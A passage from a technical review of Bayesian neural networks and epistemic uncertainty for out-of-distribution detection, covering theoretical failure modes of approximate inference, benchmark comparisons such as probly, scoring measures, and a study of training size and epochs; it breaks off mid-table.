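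This shows only that the two aims can conflict. The difference in test error is also small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.016 for the RBF kernel and 0.008 for the periodic one. If the function really does repeat, the periodic model's predictions are accurate far from the data, so its low uncertainty there is justified. It would be a failure only for a user who wants to flag every input from a new source.

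### Always-black pixels

Bayesian networks can also disagree strongly on unfamiliar inputs and predict badly as a result. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero, so changing the weight doesn't affect the training predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, however many training images there are.

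Suppose a test image has noise in its corners. Each sampled network multiplies the noise by a different random weight and passes the result to the next layer. The predictions then vary between networks, which fits the original intuition about unfamiliar inputs. But the digit in the middle may still be legible, and the random contributions interfere with recognising it.

Ordinary training avoids this problem because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. Training with this penalty is equivalent to searching for the single most probable setting of the weights under a Gaussian prior. Since nonzero corner weights don't improve the fit to the training data, the penalty drives them to zero, and the corners stop affecting the trained network's output.

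Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training data. In convolutional networks, it happens when such a sum is constant across the small image patches that the first layer processes. To test the theory, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian network but hardly affected the ordinary one. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

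The loss of accuracy can be large. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 44% accurate, against 69% for ordinary training, even though it was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images. A user who needs good predictions on slightly altered images may therefore not want this kind of disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not OOD detection, so their results do not show how well the extra disagreement would detect OOD inputs. One of their remedies is a prior with very little variance in the directions that the training data do not use. It improves accuracy on most kinds of altered image, but it should also remove much of the disagreement that would have flagged them.

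### What approximate inference changes

Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem with unused weights because each member is an ordinary trained network. By the same reasoning, they lose this source of disagreement. An approximation can therefore differ from the exact posterior on the inputs that matter for OOD detection.

Foong and colleagues prove that this happens in the gap between two clusters of training data. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer under Monte Carlo dropout and under variational inference with independent Gaussians. The dropout case is the simpler one. If dropout does not apply to the inputs, the first-layer weights are fixed and the variance of the output is

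$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b],$$

where $w_i$ is the output weight of hidden unit $i$, $b$ is the output bias, and $a_i(x)$ is the unit's value before the ReLU. Each $a_i(x)$ changes linearly with $x$, so every term in the sum is convex, and so is the total. On a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must be low everywhere between them. Correlations between the weights could break this pattern, but the approximation assumes that there are none.

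Variational inference has a slightly looser limit. On certain lines, including those through the origin, the variance at a point between two inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, it can be at most 0.14 in the part of the gap that the theorem covers. This limit comes from the form of the approximation, so no choice of prior or optimiser can change it.

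The exact posterior has no such limit. Foong and colleagues compared the methods on two clusters of training points, using a network with 50 hidden units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty in the gap than near the data. Variational inference and dropout gave uncertainty as low in the gap as at the clusters. These findings are consistent with the results on rings and clusters above, because exact inference with a ReLU network raises uncertainty in a gap, but by less than an RBF kernel would.

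Deeper networks can solve the problem in principle, because with two hidden layers both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. In practice, training did not produce such solutions, and the spread in the gap was often about ten times too small. When Foong and colleagues started variational inference from a solution with the right uncertainty, further training removed that uncertainty. This suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

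They also tested the consequences on a 14-feature dataset about ship engines. Each model started with five labelled examples and then chose 50 more, each time taking the one with the highest predicted variance. This should help if high variance marks unfamiliar inputs. With one hidden layer, choosing by variance instead of at random lowered the final test error from 0.12 to 0.04 for the Gaussian process, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.94 for variational inference and from 0.22 to 0.69 for dropout. Variational inference had left out entire clusters near the middle of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing by variance was about as good as choosing at random for both approximations.

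### Confidence very far from the data

Approximate inference does better on inputs far outside the data in any direction. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Multiplying an input by a growing factor $\delta$ eventually takes it into a region it never leaves, where the raw class scores grow in proportion to $\delta$. The softmax then gives one class a probability approaching 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in two-class problems.

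Suppose that only the last layer is Bayesian, with weights of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\phi$ be the features that the earlier layers compute. The probability of the predicted class is approximately the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, of

$$z = \frac{|\mu^\top \phi|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

As $\delta$ increases, the score in the numerator and the spread of the scores in the denominator both grow in proportion to it. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant of at most $\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance that $\Sigma$ gives in any direction.

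This keeps the confidence below 1 but does not guarantee that it is low. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, the limit on confidence is 83% when $\lambda = 1$ and above 99.9999% when $\lambda = 0.01$. The variance of the weights usually shrinks with more training data, so the guarantee tends to weaken. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore adjust the prior variance after training to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on random noise. As tested, the method thus depends on a kind of OOD data, although the noise is easy to generate.

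They tested the method with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose width comes from the curvature of the loss. The OOD inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, making only the last layer Bayesian raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. With all ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method worked equally well on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.096. An approximation covering all the layers reached 0.973 on MNIST. The gain was small for ordinary OOD images. With house numbers as the OOD images for CIFAR-10, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so a guarantee about inputs infinitely far from the training data hardly applies to them.

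### What the prior must provide

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broader objection to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. The paper argues that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses onto one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD.

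The conclusion is sound, but uncertainty does not always collapse with more data. No matter how many training points there are, the variance under an RBF kernel returns to its prior value far from the data, and the weights on always-black pixels keep their prior. D'Angelo and Henning similarly note that disagreement outside the region the data cover may survive even with infinite data. The collapse depends on whether the training inputs are enough to determine the function elsewhere. In the straight-line example they are, so uncertainty at any fixed input vanishes as data accumulate.

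The method therefore needs a prior under which we can infer little about the outputs on OOD inputs from the outputs on familiar ones. The prior must also have enough variance at the OOD inputs that, after training, predictions still disagree more there than on familiar inputs. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee either property, and approximate inference can lose them even if the prior has them.

Recent work suggests that standard ReLU networks often lack the first. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds that functions sampled from a ReLU network's prior are nearly straight lines over the range of a one-dimensional test problem, so their values at distant inputs are correlated, much as they are with the straight-line kernel. On eight small tabular datasets, an ensemble using a prior with an adjustable length scale had a mean AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.749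 for one using the ReLU prior.

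## How well does the method detect unfamiliar inputs in experiments?

On standard image benchmarks, the predictions of sampled networks usually differ more on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. But detection is often only slightly better than with a single ordinary network, and some Bayesian methods show no improvement.

The broadest recent comparison is the *probly* benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026. The in-distribution images in its larger test come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every method starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. There are two "near" OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, which show objects similar to those in ImageNet. The two "far" sets are iNaturalist, which has photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, which has images of surfaces and patterns. A smaller test uses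 an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near set and four other collections as the far sets. The table gives the mean AUROC over three runs for ten of the 26 or so entries:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
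| Single network, feature density | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational inference | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
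| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The ten-member deep ensemble beat the single network in all four columns. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.041 higher on far images but only 0.006 higher on near ones. If the scores of familiar and OOD images followed normal distributions with equal variance, then at a 5% false alarm rate the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.820, would flag about 36% of the far images, and the single network, with 0.779, about 29%. Real scores are not normal, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that even the ensemble would miss more than half of the far images.

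Variational inference did not beat the single network in any column. Monte Carlo dropout roughly matched it on ImageNet and did worse on CIFAR-10, although both methods used 100 sampled predictions per image. The Laplace approximation did as well as the ensemble on ImageNet but fell slightly below the single network on CIFAR-10.

The use of shared pretrained weights may have affected some of the ImageNet results. The ensemble members all started from the same weights and differed only through randomness in training, so they were probably more alike than members with separate random starts. For variational inference, Hofman and colleagues centred the prior on the pretrained weights, which may have kept the sampled networks close to one solution. This was not strictly a prior, because the weights already came from training on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 networks had no pretrained weights, and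 variational inference did even worse there relative to the single network.

### Why evidential networks did badly

The last two rows of the table are evidential methods. An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, so it can express epistemic uncertainty without any sampling. For each class it produces a positive number $\alpha_c$, which represents the evidence for that class. With $C$ classes, the epistemic score is

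$$\frac{C}{\sum_{c}\alpha_c},$$

which is high when there is little evidence for any class.

The posterior network came last on ImageNet, where it did barely better than guessing. Evidential deep learning also did worse than the single network, but it beat five other methods on the far sets. Hofman and colleagues see these results as support for earlier criticism that evidential networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, though they did not test what caused the results.

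One plausible cause is that the training labels give the correct class for each image but not how much evidence the network should report. The posterior network may also perform poorly with many classes. It compresses each ImageNet photograph to 16 numbers and fits a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its AUROC on far images was 0.887.

### Which measure of disagreement works best

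The same set of sampled predictions can give different scores, depending on how the detector measures disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three measures on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. All three average some distance between each sampled prediction $p_t$ and the mean prediction $\bar{p}$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(p_t, \bar{p}).$$

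If $D$ is the KL divergence, the result is mutual information. For the Brier measure, $D$ is the squared distance. For the zero-one measure, $D$ is the probability that a network assigns to its own most probable class minus the probability it assigns to the most probable class in the mean prediction.

Suppose one network gives probabilities of 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and another gives 60% and 40%. Mutual information is 0.063 and the Brier measure is 0.045. The zero-one measure is zero because both networks choose the cat, even though one is much less sure.

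The next table gives the mean AUROC over three OOD sets: CIFAR-100, house numbers and Places365, a collection of scenes.

| Method | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.706 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.863 | 0.855 | 0.765 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.820 |

Mutual information was best for every method on every OOD set, but its lead over the Brier measure was never more than 0.013. The zero-one measure did much worse because it ignores differences in confidence that don't change the predicted class. Hofman and colleagues (2025) warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of OOD data. In the later *probly* benchmark, which compared more methods and included ImageNet, mutual information again came first in almost every case.

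Even so, another score can sometimes make better use of an ensemble than mutual information. The credal wrapper in the first table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all sets of class probabilities within those ranges. On near ImageNet images, changing the score in this way raised the AUROC by 0.017, almost three times the gain from replacing one network with ten.

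A possible reason is that a single disagreeing network raises the credal score more than it raises mutual information. If nine of ten networks are certain that an image shows a cat and the tenth is certain that it shows a dog, mutual information is 0.325, less than half of its two-class maximum. The credal score is at its maximum of 0.693, because the networks' probabilities for each class range from 0 to 1.

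Differences in training can matter more than the choice of measure. For a deep ensemble of 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by mutual information, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.872 in the 2025 study and 0.948 in the *probly* benchmark. That difference is larger than the gap between the single network and the ensemble in any column of the first table. It is therefore hard to compare one method's AUROC with another's when they come from different papers.

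### Disagreement in a pendulum experiment

Image benchmarks do not show how uncertainty changes as an input moves steadily away from the training data, because distance between images is hard to define. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, used a physical problem in which the distance is clear. Their networks had to predict gravitational acceleration from simulated measurements of a pendulum: its length $L$, its mass, its maximum angle and ten noisy readings of its period $T$. The correct answer follows from

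$$g = 4\pi^2\frac{L}{T^2}.$$

The 90,000 training examples had pendulum lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres and values of $g$ between 5 and 15 m/s². Caldeira and Nord then tested the networks on longer pendulums and values of $g$ outside the training range. They compared deep ensembles, variational inference and concrete dropout, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its dropout rate during training. Each method produced ten predictions per input.

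The epistemic uncertainty of the ensembles and the variational networks rose slowly with distance from the training range. With dropout, it stayed near zero for most inputs, however far away they were. The learned dropout rate had fallen below 0.0001 in every layer. At that rate, a network with 300 hidden units usually drops no units in ten passes, so all ten predictions are identical. The *probly* benchmark avoids this failure by fixing the rate at 0.5.

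Caldeira and Nord also checked whether the total uncertainty, including the noise estimate, matched the size of the errors. They used a miscalibration score that is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 at worst:

| Pendulum length | Deep ensemble | Variational inference | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.21 |

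Dropout was the best calibrated method within the training range but the worst outside it, so anyone choosing a method by its calibration on familiar data would have picked the wrong one.

The ensembles and variational networks had a different problem when $g$ was above 15. Every network predicted a value near the top of the training range and never above it, so the networks shared the same error and disagreed far too little to reflect it. A rising spread in their predictions can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, because detection depends only on the order of the scores, but it does not reliably estimate how wrong the prediction is.

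### Near and far OOD inputs

Near OOD images should be harder to detect because they share more features with the training classes. This holds for CIFAR-10 in the first table, where every method has a higher AUROC on the far sets. The ImageNet averages show the pattern less clearly, since the single network and several other methods did almost equally well on the near and far sets.

With mutual information as the uncertainty score, the ImageNet ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, although both count as near OOD sets. The far sets fell in between, at 0.825 for Textures and 0.815 for iNaturalist. SSB-hard consists of classes chosen because they are easy to confuse with ImageNet classes, which probably makes it unusually difficult. On CIFAR-10, the far set Places365 was also slightly harder for the ensemble to detect than the near set CIFAR-100. The labels "near" and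 "far" describe how similar the subject matter seems to that of the training images, which doesn't always match how hard a set is to detect.

Methods that do well on near images tend to do well on far ones too. In Paplhám and colleagues' study of fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between near and far performance was 0.92. The feature density method was an exception on ImageNet, where it beat the single network on far images but was much worse on near ones.

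### Cheaper scores from one network

A single network can supply several OOD scores without any sampling. The simplest is the maximum probability, the probability of the predicted class, with low values indicating an OOD input. The energy score uses the raw class scores $f_c(x)$ before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

An input's energy is high when all its raw scores are low. The softmax output doesn't show this because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Feature-distance methods instead measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples, usually in the layer before the output.

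The *probly* results show that an ensemble of networks is not always worth the extra training time. Temperature scaling divides all raw class scores by one number, which the user fits on held-out familiar data. It never changes the predicted class, but on near ImageNet images it gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.788) than mutual information from ten networks (0.783). The ensemble did better on far images. Training on ImageNet took roughly 25 hours for an ensemble-based method and three hours for a single network.

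The feature density method in the first table, called deep deterministic uncertainty, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags inputs with a low density. It also constrains the network during training so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs. On CIFAR-10 it performed about as well as the deep ensemble, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it when computation is limited. Its AUROC was 0.681 on near ImageNet images, so it is worth testing on similar data before use.

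In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. They removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, gave the weakest results. Aleatoric uncertainty and maximum probability, a single confidence score, both did better. The paper also cites three earlier benchmarks in which aleatoric measures detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones.

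In their test, unlike in ordinary OOD detection, a score gets credit for removing CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble misclassifies, as well as for removing images of house numbers. Many misclassified images are ambiguous, so the test favours scores that include aleatoric uncertainty. This could explain part of the conflict with the *probly* results, but it does not explain the three earlier benchmarks. Experiments have not yet settled whether epistemic uncertainty is the best part of total uncertainty to use for OOD detection.

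Single-network scores also have a weakness, because their performance depends heavily on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 such scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The OOD images came from eight datasets. OOD detection improved with classification accuracy only up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76%, although many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier would also be better at OOD detection. Among networks more accurate than the standard version, average AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the rank correlation was weak, at −0.08.

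The decline was large for ReAct and SCALE, two methods that adjust a network's internal activations and usually then compute an energy score. Scores based on the geometry or statistics of the features were more stable. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that blend images or soften labels, which squeeze the features together and make familiar and OOD inputs overlap more. They also tuned some of the scores on a validation set that included OOD images, an advantage that a user facing unknown inputs would not have.

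None of the 21 scores is Bayesian, and *probly* does not yet include the energy score, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether an ensemble beats the best single-network score. But they show that comparing an ensemble only with the maximum probability from one standard network is too easy a test.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of score. Training a classifier teaches it features that separate its training classes, but does not require it to learn features that separate those classes from everything else. A high uncertainty score reflects uncertainty about which known label to assign, whereas an OOD detector has to determine whether the input came from a different source. The score can therefore be high for a familiar image that is hard to label and low for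 an OOD image that is easy to mislabel.

One of the paper's experiments shows how the second case arises. A network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and the OOD images showed dogs. Fur, eyes and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a vehicle, so the network never had to learn what separates cats from dogs. The features of the two animals overlapped heavily, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

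The same reasoning applies to a Bayesian network. If every plausible network uses fur and legs to recognise cats, they will all confidently classify the dog as a cat, and drawing more samples from the posterior will not produce disagreement.

A larger test in the paper suggests that the problem also affects networks trained on many classes. The test used four networks trained on ImageNet and a linear classifier fitted to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. Even though the classifier was trained on labelled OOD examples, it could not clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. The paper treats the remaining error as a limit on any detector that uses those features.

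Choosing which features to use is also difficult. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a particular OOD set, the AUROC of a standard distance measure rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set could work poorly for another, so a user cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

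The linear classifier sets a limit for the features of one network, but the members of an ensemble may learn different features. For example, one member might recognise cats by their faces and another by their fur, so they could disagree about an animal with only one of the two. This helps only if training produces such variety.

*Mining the Shadows* (2026) analyzes OOD inputs that receive a high score for one class but have an unusual pattern of scores for the remaining classes. A dog might score as highly on "cat" as a cat does, while its scores for "airplane" and "truck" differ from those of a typical cat. Under simplifying assumptions about the features, the paper gives a theoretical account of this pattern and of why strengthening it during training can improve detection. So even when predictions confidently agree on the top class, the scores for the other classes may still help show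 whether an input is familiar. Mutual information would reflect little of this information when one class has nearly all the probability.

Faulty benchmarks also explain some failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data. The benchmark penalised the detector for correctly treating those images as familiar, giving it an AUROC of 0.326. Correcting the error raised the AUROC to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to the "wrong question" objection, since a faulty benchmark can be repaired, while a missing feature cannot be recovered from the classifier's outputs.

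The objection is a convincing argument against any guarantee of detection, but detectors can still work in practice. An AUROC above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 shows that features learned for classification often reveal unfamiliar images. How often they do depends on what the network had to learn to tell the training classes apart.

### OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Paplhám and colleagues argue that regret, the avoidable part of a prediction's expected error, is a better test of epistemic uncertainty than OOD detection. When error is measured by log loss, an exact Bayesian model's mutual information is its average regret under the posterior.

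A one-dimensional regression problem with three unusual regions illustrates the difference. In the first, the true function oscillates quickly and the fitted model follows it badly despite having training data there, so regret is high even though the inputs are familiar. The second region has few training points, so an ideal OOD detector flags it whether or not the predictions are good. The third has noisy labels, which make the total error large even for a perfect model. A method that correctly finds regret would score poorly on an OOD test on this problem.

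The two rankings were almost uncorrelated on CIFAR-10, as described earlier, but they agree more on some other datasets. On face photographs with repeated age estimates, the rank correlation between OOD detection and finding regret was 0.64 for near OOD images and 0.47 for far ones. Across five other image datasets with stable regret rankings, the median correlation was 0.21. OOD detection thus carries some information about epistemic uncertainty on some datasets, but too little to replace a direct test.

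Aldomà and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same mismatch. They propose a third kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty, based on how probable the input is under the training distribution. A detector would estimate this probability directly and combine it with the network's prediction. In their CIFAR-10 test, multiplying the predicted class probability by the true input density gave a large improvement, but the true density is unavailable in practice.

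They acknowledge that estimating that density is the main obstacle. Image-generating models trained for this purpose sometimes give OOD images a higher probability than familiar ones. Their other argument, based on the $\log T$ limit on mutual information, is less damaging for detection, because the limit affects how inputs are ranked only if many of their scores come close to it.

### Deliberately altered inputs

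Unlike the OOD images in the benchmarks above, adversarial inputs are deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) found mutual information promising for detecting such inputs. They also identified failures of Monte Carlo dropout and proposed using an ensemble of dropout networks.

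Later tests were much less encouraging. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that even relatively simple attacks on Bayesian networks undermined both the predicted labels and the use of uncertainty to detect altered or OOD inputs. They traced earlier claims of built-in robustness partly to conceptual and experimental errors. A crude approximation to the posterior cannot fully explain the failures, because they also occurred in networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more accurately.

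## What happened when one study varied training size and epochs?

Ancell and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Washington, trained the same kind of Bayesian network on different amounts of data and for different numbers of epochs, a comparison the benchmarks above don't make. They then measured how well the network's predictive spread detected two kinds of OOD image. Detection improved with more data and with more epochs. However, their settings suggest that the networks with more data also trained for many more optimiser steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

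### The task and the network

The researchers generated their own images, so they could make as many as they needed and control what was in them. Each is a 40 × 40 greyscale picture of background noise, and half also contain an "event", a bright blob somewhere in the noise. The network has to predict the event's amplitude, which determines how bright and how wide the blob is. Images without an event have an amplitude of 0. Brightness has an upper limit, as in a real camera sensor, so strong events turn a large patch white. Above an amplitude of about 21, the whole image is white.

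The network is convolutional and uses variational inference, with an independent Gaussian for each weight and a standard normal prior. It is trained with Flipout, which makes the gradients less erratic by giving each image in a batch its own nearly independent weight noise. The standard settings are 10,000 training images, batches of 64, 600 epochs and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate (the number that scales each update) of 0.0001. Ancell and colleagues sampled 100 networks to measure the spread of predictions for each image. With these settings, the root mean squared error on 2,000 new images was 2.02.

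### Uncertainty on familiar images

The spread varied a lot even among in-distribution images. It was low for images without an event and for events with an amplitude below 10, which are barely visible. It was highest for amplitudes between 10 and 15 and fell again above 16. Ancell and colleagues attribute this to how varied the images are. Empty images all look alike and make up half the training set, and very strong events all produce a large white patch. A medium event is clearly visible but small, so moving it changes the image a lot, and a new image is less likely to resemble one from training. The drop above 16 counts against the simpler explanation that brighter images always produce a larger spread.

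These medium events affect detection because they help set the threshold. If nearly all of the largest 5% of spreads come from images with events, the threshold is at about the 90th percentile for those images. The detector then flags an OOD image only if it produces more disagreement than most medium events.

By contrast, aleatoric uncertainty, which the network predicts as a second output, was highest for empty images and weak events, because noise makes it hard to distinguish an amplitude of 0 from one of 10. A detector that used total uncertainty might therefore raise false alarms on ordinary empty images.

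In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on 15,000 images with a wide range of background noise and tested it at nine noise levels. Aleatoric uncertainty generally rose with the noise, apart from an unexpectedly high value at the lowest level. Epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as expected, because the training data included the whole range of noise.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

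The first OOD set consists of event images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The second consists of ImageNet photographs reduced to 40 × 40 pixels. Ancell and colleagues also made milder versions of the first set by corrupting fewer pixels, and of the second by blending each event image with a photograph.

The spreads of familiar and OOD images moved further apart as the corruption increased. The difference was clearer for salt-and-pepper noise than for blended photographs. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the harsh black and white pixels look less like the training images than the softer, blended photographs do.

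### More data, more epochs and wider networks

To test the effect of training, Ancell and colleagues used 500 in-distribution images, 500 ImageNet images and 500 images with 40% of their pixels corrupted. They calculated the separation index, the share of OOD images flagged at a 5% false alarm rate, and averaged it over five networks with different random seeds. They ran three sweeps, each changing one setting:

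| Setting varied | Training images | Epochs | Separation index | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 100 to 60,000 | 600 (inferred) | Rose | Fell |
| Epochs | 10,000 (inferred) | Varied | Rose | Fell |
| Filters per layer | 10,000 (inferred) | 300 | Rose, then levelled off | Fell unevenly |

The first sweep used 20 training sizes, each about 1.4 times the previous one. The results appear mostly in plots, with no tables of values, so the direction of each trend is clear but its exact size is not.

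Small differences between neighbouring points on these curves mean little, because each index comes from only 500 OOD images. A rise across 20 training sizes on two OOD sets is much less likely to be due to chance.

The third sweep changed the number of filters, the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, in the first two layers. Separation tended to improve with more filters and was best in the range from 8 and 16 filters to 32 and 64. When Ancell and colleagues present the results, they suggest that further filters bring diminishing returns. But in their conclusion, they say that separation was greater in this range than in networks with more or fewer filters, which would mean that adding filters eventually made detection worse. Every network in this sweep trained for 300 epochs, so the larger ones may also have needed more training than they received.

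In the first two sweeps, prediction error on new in-distribution images fell as separation rose. Ancell and colleagues conclude that this task has no trade-off between accurate prediction and OOD detection. Their result does not contradict D'Angelo and Henning's example of such a trade-off, because D'Angelo and Henning compared different priors and this study used only one. A network that has not finished training could be bad at both prediction and detection, and more training could improve both.

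### Does the spread follow the density of the data?

In an appendix, Ancell and colleagues test a stronger claim, from an earlier thesis on Bayesian regression: that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the probability density of the input. Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so they used images of only four pixels. The brightness of each pixel came independently from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at middle grey and falls to zero at black and white. Multiplying the four pixel densities gives the exact density of an image. The label was a weighted sum of the pixels plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

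$$Y = -2X_{1,1} + 3X_{1,2} - 4X_{2,1} + 8X_{2,2} + \varepsilon.$$

They trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 of these images for 150 epochs, then measured its spread on 3,000 images chosen at random from an even grid of brightness values. On average, its spread was larger for rarer images.

This supports a link between rarity and uncertainty, but the spread cannot be exactly inversely proportional to the density. The density is zero at the edges of the grid, so the spread there would have to be infinite.

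The test also can't distinguish the effect of rarity from the effect of distance, because the rarest images are the ones farthest from the average training image. Ordinary linear regression, which makes no estimate of density, would give a similar result. Each pixel has a variance of 0.05, so the variance of the regression's prediction at an image $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}{0.05}\right),$$

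where $\bar{x}$ is the average image, $n$ is the number of training images and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise. The spread at a corner of the grid is about 4.6 times the spread at the centre.

A better test would use data with a gap in the middle of its distribution, such as images whose pixels are dark or light but rarely grey. All-grey images would be rare but close to the average, so linear regression would give them the lowest uncertainty. Variational networks might fail in the same way, since they gave too little uncertainty between clusters in the experiments by Foong and colleagues.

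### Comparison with a GAN

Ancell and colleagues also compared their detector with the discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces imitation images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real training images. Because the discriminator learns to recognise images that don't belong to the training set, it can also serve as an OOD detector. The researchers gave it an architecture and learning settings similar to the Bayesian network's and averaged the results over five networks.

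The two detectors flagged similar shares of the salt-and-pepper images, except when about 5% to 30% of the pixels were corrupted. The Bayesian network flagged fewer of the images blended with ImageNet photographs than the discriminator did.

Ancell and colleagues contradict themselves about the ImageNet result. They write that the share of images the Bayesian detector flags levels off at around 0.6 to 0.7, but then conclude that roughly 60% to 70% of ImageNet images are *not* flagged. The first statement is more likely to be right, because the plot's caption and the description of its vertical axis both refer to the share classified as OOD. In that case, the detector misses only 30% to 40% of the images.

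Their overall verdict is also inconsistent. They say in the introduction that the two methods have similar sensitivity, but in the conclusion they say that the Bayesian method lags behind. The second statement fits the ImageNet results better. The Bayesian network does have a practical advantage, since it both predicts the amplitude and detects OOD images. A user of the discriminator would need to train another network to predict the amplitude.

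### Data and optimiser steps changed together

The main problem with the training-size sweep is that the number of optimiser steps probably rose along with the number of images. Ancell and colleagues do not give a separate number of epochs for this sweep. They refer to their standard network, whose description specifies batches of 64 and 600 epochs. If every training size used those settings, the totals would be as follows:

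| Training images | Steps per epoch | Total steps | Approximate limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 9,600 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 94,200 | 9.4 |
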